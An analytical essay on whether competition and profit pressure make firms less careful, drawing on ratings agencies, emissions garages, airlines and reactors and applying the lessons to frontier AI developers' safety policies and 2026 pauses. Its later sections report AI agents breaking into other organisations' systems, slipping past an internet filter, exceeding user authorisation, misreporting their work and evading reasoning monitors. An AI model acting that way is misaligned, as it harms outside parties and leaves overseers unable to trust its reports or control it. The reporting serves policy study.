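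The most telling comparison is between older and newer cars, because mechanics could cheat more easily on the older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after many miles of driving. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. Pass rates rose with the number of competing garages only for the older cars. Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

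With each extra rival, pass rates rose about four times as much at garages in their first year as at established garages. This fits the franchise-value argument, because new garages had little future profit to protect (40 percent closed within a year). But new garages without a nearby rival passed slightly fewer cars than established ones did, so poor prospects alone didn't make them lenient.

Because the state fixed the price, rivals couldn't reduce a garage's margin on each test, but they could take its customers, which made cheating more valuable. Setting a minimum price for access to AI models to protect developers' profits could carry a similar risk, because developers that couldn't undercut one another might compete by refusing fewer requests.

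### Airlines after a bad year

The American government stopped controlling domestic air fares and routes after 1978. Economists had argued that when regulators kept fares high, airlines competed by offering better service. Many people therefore worried that airlines would spend less on things passengers couldn't see, including safety. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes a lawyer who claimed in 1990 that price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

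The accident rate nevertheless continued its long decline after deregulation. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving at the same time, so the decline doesn't prove competition was harmless. The rate might have fallen faster without deregulation.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with its accidents in the *following* year, so the cost of those accidents couldn't have caused the low profit. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and conditions that varied from year to year.

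Lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at small and midsize airlines. Rose found a similar pattern for "incidents", hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. In the early 1980s, there were 87 incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. But incident counts depend on what airlines choose to report, and a careful airline may report more. Accidents are hard to hide, but the average airline had only about 1.3 a year and a fatal one about every six years, so chance accounts for much of the difference between airlines.

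An unprofitable airline might have more accidents because it is short of cash for training and maintenance, because it is close to bankruptcy and its shareholders have little left to lose, or because it expects such low profits that its reputation is no longer worth protecting. Rose's accident data couldn't distinguish between these explanations, though they have different implications for AI. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but it was better able to pay for tests than a struggling airline and had more to lose.

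Rose doesn't treat her result as an argument for or against deregulation. That would require knowing how much deregulation changed profits, and whether airlines had been spending too little or too much on safety before.

A later study complicates the link with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. This may be because managers close to a target save small amounts on safety to reach it, probably without thinking of it that way. An AI developer that had just gone public might feel the same temptation near the end of a quarter, even if it was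 in no danger of failing.

### Reactors that earned money only when they ran

Deregulation raised similar fears about nuclear power. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. State regulators let them earn a return on their investment that depended little on how well the reactors ran. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits. Others expected the owners to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns, according to *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2011), an early version of the main study of these sales.

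The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014), compares changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. For example, if safety problems fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, this method would attribute two of the four avoided problems to the sale. Hausman found that safety improved on a variety of measures after the sales, while the reactors produced more electricity. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

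This is probably because a reactor that shuts down earns nothing in a competitive market. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, and most of its costs continue during a shutdown. If a worn valve forces a 30-day shutdown, the owner loses nearly $29 million in sales. Replacing the valve early protects that income and also makes an accident less likely.

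Before the sales, the utilities had more secure profits but little reason to be careful, because bad management put little of that profit at risk. Competition probably made reactor owners more careful because a fault would cost them more, even if their future profits became less certain.

But the sales also concentrated ownership among experienced operators. Companies that bought several reactors could hire specialists and apply what they learned at one plant to the others, so part of the improvement may have come from this concentration rather than from competition.

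Results from other countries also suggest that competition isn't enough to improve reliability. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors around the world and found that the effect of opening electricity markets on their reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American reactors were also much more reliable than those in other rich countries that had opened their markets earlier and more fully. Reliability is not the same as safety, but it is what the new owners had the strongest financial reason to improve.

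None of these American reactors had a meltdown after its sale, so Hausman's evidence is about lesser problems. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain the improvement, since federal law limits what a reactor's owner must pay after a disaster. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down an unsafe plant, supervised both the old and new owners.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four industries on the points that seem to matter most.

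| Industry | What the paying customer wants | Whether failure stops the firm's income | Minimum standard | Pressure studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | A high grade | Rarely, and years later | Weak | More competition |
| Emissions tests | A pass | Only if the state catches the garage | Strict, but easy to evade | More competition |
| Airlines | Safety, but passengers can't judge it | Partly, after a crash | Strong | Lower profit |
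| Nuclear power | Electricity | Immediately, if the reactor shuts down | Strong | New owners and more competition |

Competition tends to give paying customers more of what they want. Owners of polluting cars wanted garages to pass them in emissions tests despite their exhaust, and competition between garages made it easier to find one that would. Anyone who relies on customers to discipline AI developers therefore has to specify which customers they mean and what those customers want.

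Competition can help where customers dislike misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but this effect was significant only for those that faced competition. This is good evidence that customers punish a firm more when they can go elsewhere. It is less relevant to garages, whose customers benefit from the cheating.

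Firms also respond most readily to failures that quickly cost them money. A reactor's owner starts losing sales within hours of a failure, while a rating agency may collect fees for a decade before a bad rating embarrasses it.

A minimum standard helps if the regulator can tell when a firm breaks it. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, yet competition still affected test results for older cars. Competition had no clear effect on results for newer cars, because their test was harder to manipulate. The study of sovereign ratings similarly found that regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings for market share.

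None of these studies tests every step of the franchise-value argument. Rose measured profits but not competition. Bennett and colleagues measured competition while the price was fixed, and Hausman studied a change in both competition and ownership. Becker and Milbourn come closest, but they infer competition's effect on the agencies' expected profits rather than measure it. Jiang and colleagues' study of American banks, which measured the fall in charter value, is still better evidence for the full argument. The studies of other industries are more useful for showing when competition matters even if profits don't fall.

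### Which industry frontier AI resembles

An AI developer that sells to businesses loses income when its service fails, much as a reactor's owner does when the reactor stops supplying electricity. Anthropic charges mostly by usage, so an outage or a spell of bad answers reduces its income even if nobody cancels a contract. Competition should therefore make developers more careful about ordinary faults, as Tsoy's model of travel agencies and Trout's analysis also suggest. The comparison with reactors is weaker for faults that customers take months to notice, such as subtle errors in code, because the developer can collect the revenue before its reputation suffers.

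Safeguards against misuse are much closer to emissions testing. A developer that refuses to help with a cyberattack, like a garage that fails a dirty car, protects other people by denying its customer what they want. Honest customers may also push for looser filters if the filters keep blocking legitimate work. If developers respond as garages did, safeguards will be weakest where customers can switch easily, and new developers will be the most tempted to attract customers by refusing less.

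The pressure on AI developers is probably weaker than the pressure on garages. A garage's customers care about little except the test result, while most AI customers care mainly about quality and price. Some, such as banks and hospitals, may prefer strict safeguards because misuse by their own staff or clients would embarrass them. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising. AI developers could specialise too, but one that specialised in customers who wanted no safeguards could do great harm.

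New York's newer cars suggest a remedy that doesn't require fewer competitors, which is to use tests that the tested firm can't easily manipulate. Outside evaluators could run such tests on AI models, but credit ratings give reason to be careful about who hires them. Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators will want good grades, and mistakes may go undiscovered for years. If a public body assigned the evaluators, they would have less to gain from leniency.

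Nuclear power is the industry most like frontier AI in who a catastrophic failure would harm. A reactor accident harms people who live nearby, whether or not they bought its electricity, and an AI catastrophe could harm people who had never used the model. But AI developers lack much of what gave reactor owners a reason to be careful. No American regulator licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The faults that cost an AI developer money also overlap less with those that could cause a disaster than they do for a reactor owner.

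A coding agent that deletes files or ignores its instructions annoys customers, and fixing the problem may also make the agent less dangerous. But the OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, so customers would have noticed nothing wrong with the service. A developer could protect its income and still neglect that kind of danger. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a rating agency, which can be careless for years before anything goes wrong.

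The airline evidence is another reason to watch AI developers' finances. Lower profits were associated with more accidents, even though passengers cared about safety and federal rules set a minimum standard. The link was strongest at smaller airlines, so among AI companies the greatest concern would be a small developer that is running out of money, or a large one after a steep fall in sales. Frontier models have no comparable federal standard, so a developer in that position could cut its safety work further than an airline could.

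## How frontier developers have acted under competitive pressure

The evidence on frontier developers consists of a handful of written policies and about half a dozen publicly known delays, far less than the millions of emissions tests recorded for garages. It is still enough for a rough check of two predictions. If franchise value restrains developers, those with the most to lose should hold back whatever their rivals do. If the race matters more, developers should hold back only when their rivals do the same or are too far behind to catch up.

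### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A developer's safety framework is a public policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, who work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025 (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). At least six of the thirteen refer, explicitly or implicitly, to *marginal risk* relative to competitors, which is the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already create.

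| Developer | When other models matter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities and lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms the facts, expects no meaningful rise in severe harm, announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and shares evidence of this |
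| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security have much the same abilities | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's particular model | The model doesn't reach Meta's "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Microsoft takes this into account when it rates the model's abilities |
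| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | The model doesn't reach Amazon's threshold |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain their reasoning in any detail. They argue that if a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from another company's model, a developer that refuses the same request spends time and money but protects hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues reply that the developer would first have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little danger. Developers struggle to judge how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret, which would make it harder to tell whether they are weaker.

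For many kinds of harm, relaxing safeguards would add danger even if a rival's model were equally unsafe. Harmful health advice reaches more people as the number using weakly protected models grows. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Criminals may also be unaware of the rival's model, or may do more damage by using both models together.

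One careless release could lead every developer to loosen its standards, because once a second developer relaxes its safeguards to match the first, a third can cite both. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, but that only keeps its safeguards slightly above the weakest developer's. Standards could also decline slowly. If six developers in turn each accept a change that raises the total danger by 5 percent, the danger is 34 percent higher after one round and 80 percent higher after two, although no single change was large. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

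These clauses fit the race view better than the franchise-value view, because a firm only protecting its own future profits would care mainly about what its own model might do. But a clause shows what a company wants to be free to do, and the company may never use all of that freedom. The wording Meta, Microsoft and Amazon chose may also be just a way of measuring danger.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

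Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint and later withdrew it. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

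Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, now separates the precautions the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others kept training and releasing models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

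Its remaining promises about competitors apply to "highly capable" models. These could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. The promises cover three situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
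- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as long as it needs to match or exceed their precautions.
- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic does not commit to delaying if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified this in version 3.1, in April. Three further revisions, up to July, kept the condition about a lead.

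The change was smaller than it looked, because since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic omits this when it describes the earlier policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence of the new version by someone who pushed for it, concedes that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

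The franchise-value argument does not easily explain the timing. Anthropic withdrew the promise during months when its annualised revenue grew about fivefold, so it very probably had more to lose than ever before. The race view explains this more easily, since a developer loses more by pausing when the market is growing fast and rivals are close.

### Pauses after accidents

Reports of shortened testing are the clearest sign that competition reduces care. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, after allowing months in earlier years. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and both explanations could be true.

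In 2026, the best-known decisions were to slow down, mostly after something had gone wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its frontier development (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). For two weeks, it stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results (Axios, August 18, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI also disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on September 3, so any delay from the pauses was probably weeks rather than months.

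Anthropic, which had also had breaches, disclosed on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By November, it had also tightened its rules for tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's Portuguese-language article *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic was following OpenAI or reacting to its own mistakes.

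OpenAI paused again in late September, stopping most training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent in training that got past an internet filter on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI had resumed by November 17, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks, and Bloomberg describes it as brief.

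Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't estimate the delay's length or cost because they don't know what release date Meta had planned.

These decisions show that developers will stop work for a few weeks after an accident, even while rivals carry on, but the decisions show little concern for dangers that have yet to cause one. A developer whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers also has practical reasons to stop, since each further breach could bring lawsuits and investigations.

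### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. OpenAI's customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better model, depending on which day in October the company had in mind. OpenAI lost whatever extra sales the new version would have brought in that time, along with the work that had gone into the old one. Anthropic also announced a delay two months later, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave other reasons for it.

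It is unclear how much safer the replacement was. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault had helped lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so it may still have been a real improvement on the cancelled version.

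The timing of the release showed the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the release came just before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised its model as outperforming Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that failed tests can stop a launch. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the fault. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that worked well for its customers but endangered other people.

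### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next frontier model is more informative, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and alignment work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

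Reports differ on whether Anthropic delayed releasing models or training them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while Mathur describes a delay in training. Delaying training would be the more demanding step, since a developer that only postpones a release can still use the new model internally and stay ahead.

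Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Still, the delay may have cost Anthropic little. The company took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If having the new model six weeks earlier would have raised sales by a tenth during those weeks, the delay cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent to $99 after the news, according to HuffPost Greece's Greek-language article *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. At that price the company was worth roughly $1.8 trillion, so the delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of ruin by 0.04 percentage points.

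The calculation changes if a developer can lose its position in six weeks. A 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of its value to a rival would add $1.8 billion to the cost. To break even, the delay would then have to lower the chance of ruin by about 0.14 percentage points, which is still a small reduction. The franchise-value argument can therefore explain this delay without appealing to conscience, but several other motives can explain it too. The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors agreed, because other news also moves shares.

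As of early December, OpenAI has resumed training and released new models. Anthropic is due to start in January but may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Neither company has announced a general halt.

### Restraint that depends on an agreement

Developers have called for much more restraint than they have adopted on their own. Amodei first called for the industry to "pace the frontier" on September 12. He wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which a developer can take alone without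 falling behind, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on speed. Anthropic's comment afterwards, which comes close to summarizing the race view, was that "you can’t do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, one of its critics, in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

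OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested measuring every developer's progress by how well its models predict text. Log-perplexity, the proposed measure, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next word or piece a probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent by the same conversion, began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years.

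Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go beyond until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He expects new and unknown abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The measure has weaknesses, some of which he lists in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test on different data, and the score doesn't capture the large gains models make by reasoning step by step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other developer's figures are available for comparison.

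OpenAI unilaterally accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing its scores, which show rivals how far it has progressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for this and considers the disadvantage real. But OpenAI hasn't promised to stop at any score on its own. It shared information but made stopping, the greater sacrifice, depend on its rivals, as the race view would predict.

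### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, and an agreement to pause could look like one. If two developers agreed to hold back new models that would have forced each other to cut prices, customers would keep paying the old prices, as they would under a cartel, even if safety were the developers' only motive.

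Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that safety cooperation between frontier developers could face antitrust objections, including that it limits output, fixes prices, divides markets or involves exchanging sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win. The antitrust agencies' joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors stopped applying in 2024, and Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead proposes new official guidance and legal safe harbours modelled on those that already protect some joint research and information sharing.

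Developers can reduce the legal danger by working through a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can also ask for a law that binds them all, as Amodei did in his November essay. He proposed giving regulators the power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks.

Antitrust law is a good explanation for why developers haven't paused together. But it doesn't generally stop a company from pausing alone, which developers have done several times, so it gives a developer little excuse to build a model that it thinks is too dangerous.

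### Models that staff think nobody should release

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt that their companies' most capable models can ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more capable than anything on the market and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem. Others want the companies to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. Several said they feared that executives would put profit first.

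The accounts are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the difficulty. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned the delay to pre-training that Amodei announced six days later.

A developer that keeps its best model to itself may sacrifice much less than the lost sales suggest. It can use the model to design the next one and to find flaws in its own software, and its rivals learn less about how far ahead it is. Outsiders who count only delayed releases could therefore think the race is slowing when it is speeding up.

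### Which motive explains the restraint

Franchise value doesn't explain well which developers paused. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have yet to earn most of their expected profits, made most of the publicly known pauses. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to protect, but Meta's chief executive saw no need for the industry to slow down. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic and OpenAI also had the best-known breaches, and other developers may have delayed models privately.

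Fear of the federal government probably wasn't the main motive either. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause because China won't. The companies might still hope to influence a future law. Amodei announced his delay and proposed legislation in the same essay, and an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to Mowshowitz. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite.

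There is stronger evidence for pressure from staff. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom have made their fears public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who stayed, supported his warning. Anthropic had decided on its delay before the Axios report of November 24, so the report can't have caused it, but the discontent was much older than the report. Staff pressure could also work through franchise value, since losing its best researchers reduces a developer's future profits.

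A stock market listing could make a developer more cautious or less. A company that is about to sell shares has a reason to avoid another embarrassing accident, but *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) points out that it also has to show investors that its models keep improving. Anthropic activated part of its safety policy just before its listing, according to Techkoll's Swedish-language article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It announced the training delay eleven days after the listing, when it already had the investors' money. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, which may have made its pauses easier. The order of events does not show whether a listing changed what a company did or only when it announced it.

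Conviction is the hardest motive to test, because a company can describe almost any decision as a matter of principle. Amodei has answered critics with a list of choices that hurt Anthropic's business, including delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and supporting California's safety law. On the other side, Calvin cites about $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's choices hurt it substantially, though in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

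The known pauses lasted only weeks, while the leading developers are often months apart. So the pauses show that developers will accept a small setback even if their competitors don't, which any of these motives could explain. No developer has yet had to choose between a long pause and its place among the leaders, and the written policies suggest that few would promise to give up that place.

### A record that would separate the motives

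No developer's pause can be cleanly compared with a case where the same pressures were absent. Anthropic's delay came within a few months of its own breaches, a resignation, a listing and a public campaign for new laws. OpenAI faced much the same pressures at the same time, so its conduct doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without them. The planned release dates are also private, and a developer whose model is late for ordinary technical reasons may prefer to call the delay a safety measure.

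Developers could fix this by recording, before testing each model, how long they expect to test it and when they plan to release it. They would then log every change and the reason for it. An outside evaluator would have to hold the record, so that nobody could rewrite it later.

Researchers could study how developers respond when a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model. The release date doesn't depend on the other developers' test results, so it works a little like an experiment. Suppose developers that compete directly with the new model cut their planned testing from 60 days to 40, while developers in other parts of the market keep theirs at 60. The 20-day difference would be good evidence that competition reduces care. If developers that had just lost a narrow lead made the largest cuts, that would favour the race view.

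Testing the franchise-value view requires a change in expected profits that doesn't affect the distance between rivals. The worldwide fall in AI shares in October 2026 may have been close to such a change, since it partly reflected doubts about spending on data centres. If developers tested their models less after such a fall and more after a recovery, franchise value would be the more likely explanation. One fall is weak evidence, but six developers that each released four models a year would provide 72 cases in three years.

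## What guarantees did to risk-taking in banking and nuclear power

Under the care condition, a firm limits its risks because a failure would cost it its future profits. A firm that expects a rescue has less to lose, but the expectation can also make it more careful, because a firm likely to survive bad luck has more future profit to protect. Banks and reactor owners have had guarantees for decades, and economists have studied how banks behaved when governments granted or withdrew them.

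### Why a rescue can work in either direction

The firm in the baseline example had a franchise worth $100 billion. A risky year brought it an extra $4 billion and a 10 percent chance of ruin, for an expected loss of $9 billion. If the government would save the business in 60 percent of failures and leave it in its owners' hands, the owners would lose the franchise only in the other 40 percent. Their expected loss would fall to 0.4 × $9 billion = $3.6 billion, which is less than the $4 billion gain, so the firm would take the risk.

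That firm was completely safe as long as it was careful, but real firms can also fail through no fault of their own, for instance in a financial panic. If outside shocks would destroy even a careful firm one year in ten, they reduce the franchise to about $53 billion and the expected loss from a risky year to about $4.3 billion, just as the shared hazard from rivals did in the earlier example. A government that covered only those shocks would restore the franchise to $100 billion and the expected loss to $9 billion.

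This second argument comes from Cordella and Levy Yeyati's *Bank bailouts* (2003). In their 1999 working paper, they call it the "value effect". They show that if a central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a severe economic shock, the value effect outweighs the moral hazard.

A rescuer can seldom stick to such a rule. A bank that lent recklessly usually fails in a recession, when its weakest borrowers stop repaying their loans and careful banks are in trouble too. Officials may have only a weekend to work out why a bank is failing. If its collapse would hurt its customers and other banks, the government has a reason to save it whatever caused the failure.

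| Chance of ruin from outside shocks | Failures the government rescues | Franchise value | Expected loss from a risky year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| None | 60% | $100 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 10% a year | None | $53 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 10% a year | Only those due to outside shocks | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| 10% a year | 60%, whatever the cause | $74 billion | $2.4 billion |

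In the last row, the rescue makes the firm both more valuable and less careful. But a rescuer that always covered outside shocks, and wrongly saved the firm in half of the failures the firm caused, would still leave an expected loss of $4.5 billion, which is enough to keep the firm careful.

Guarantees also change how lenders behave. Suppose the firm owes $40 billion and its lenders would recover only half of that if it failed. If they know it is taking a 10 percent risk of failure, they will want about $2 billion more in expected interest, which halves the gain from the gamble. Lenders with a guarantee have no reason to ask for the extra interest. Cheap loans also tempt owners to replace their own money with debt. In a later model by Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, banks choose how much to borrow, and public guarantees always lead them to borrow more and take more risk.

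### Savings and loan associations with nothing left to lose

American savings and loan associations lent their deposits mainly as home mortgages, often at fixed rates for thirty years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Regulators let many of them stay open, partly because the federal insurance fund couldn't afford to pay off all their depositors. Congress and some states also gave savings and loan associations more freedom to make risky investments, such as commercial property.

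Suppose an association owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it closes today, its owners get nothing and the insurer pays $10 million. Instead, it puts everything into a property scheme with a 20 percent chance of raising its assets to $120 million and an 80 percent chance of reducing them to $70 million. On average, the scheme loses $10 million. But the owners' expected payoff rises from nothing to 0.2 × 20 = $4 million, while the insurer's expected payout rises from $10 million to 0.8 × 30 = $24 million.

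Depositors had no reason to stop this because the government insured their deposits. An insolvent association could attract more money to gamble with by offering higher interest, and its solvent rivals then had to pay more too. More than a thousand associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers over $120 billion.

Gambling caused only part of that loss. High interest rates had done much of the damage before the gambling began, property prices later collapsed in Texas and elsewhere, and some owners committed fraud. The crisis is also a poor guide to how solvent firms behave, because the owners of an insolvent association had no franchise left to protect.

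### What German savings banks did without their guarantee

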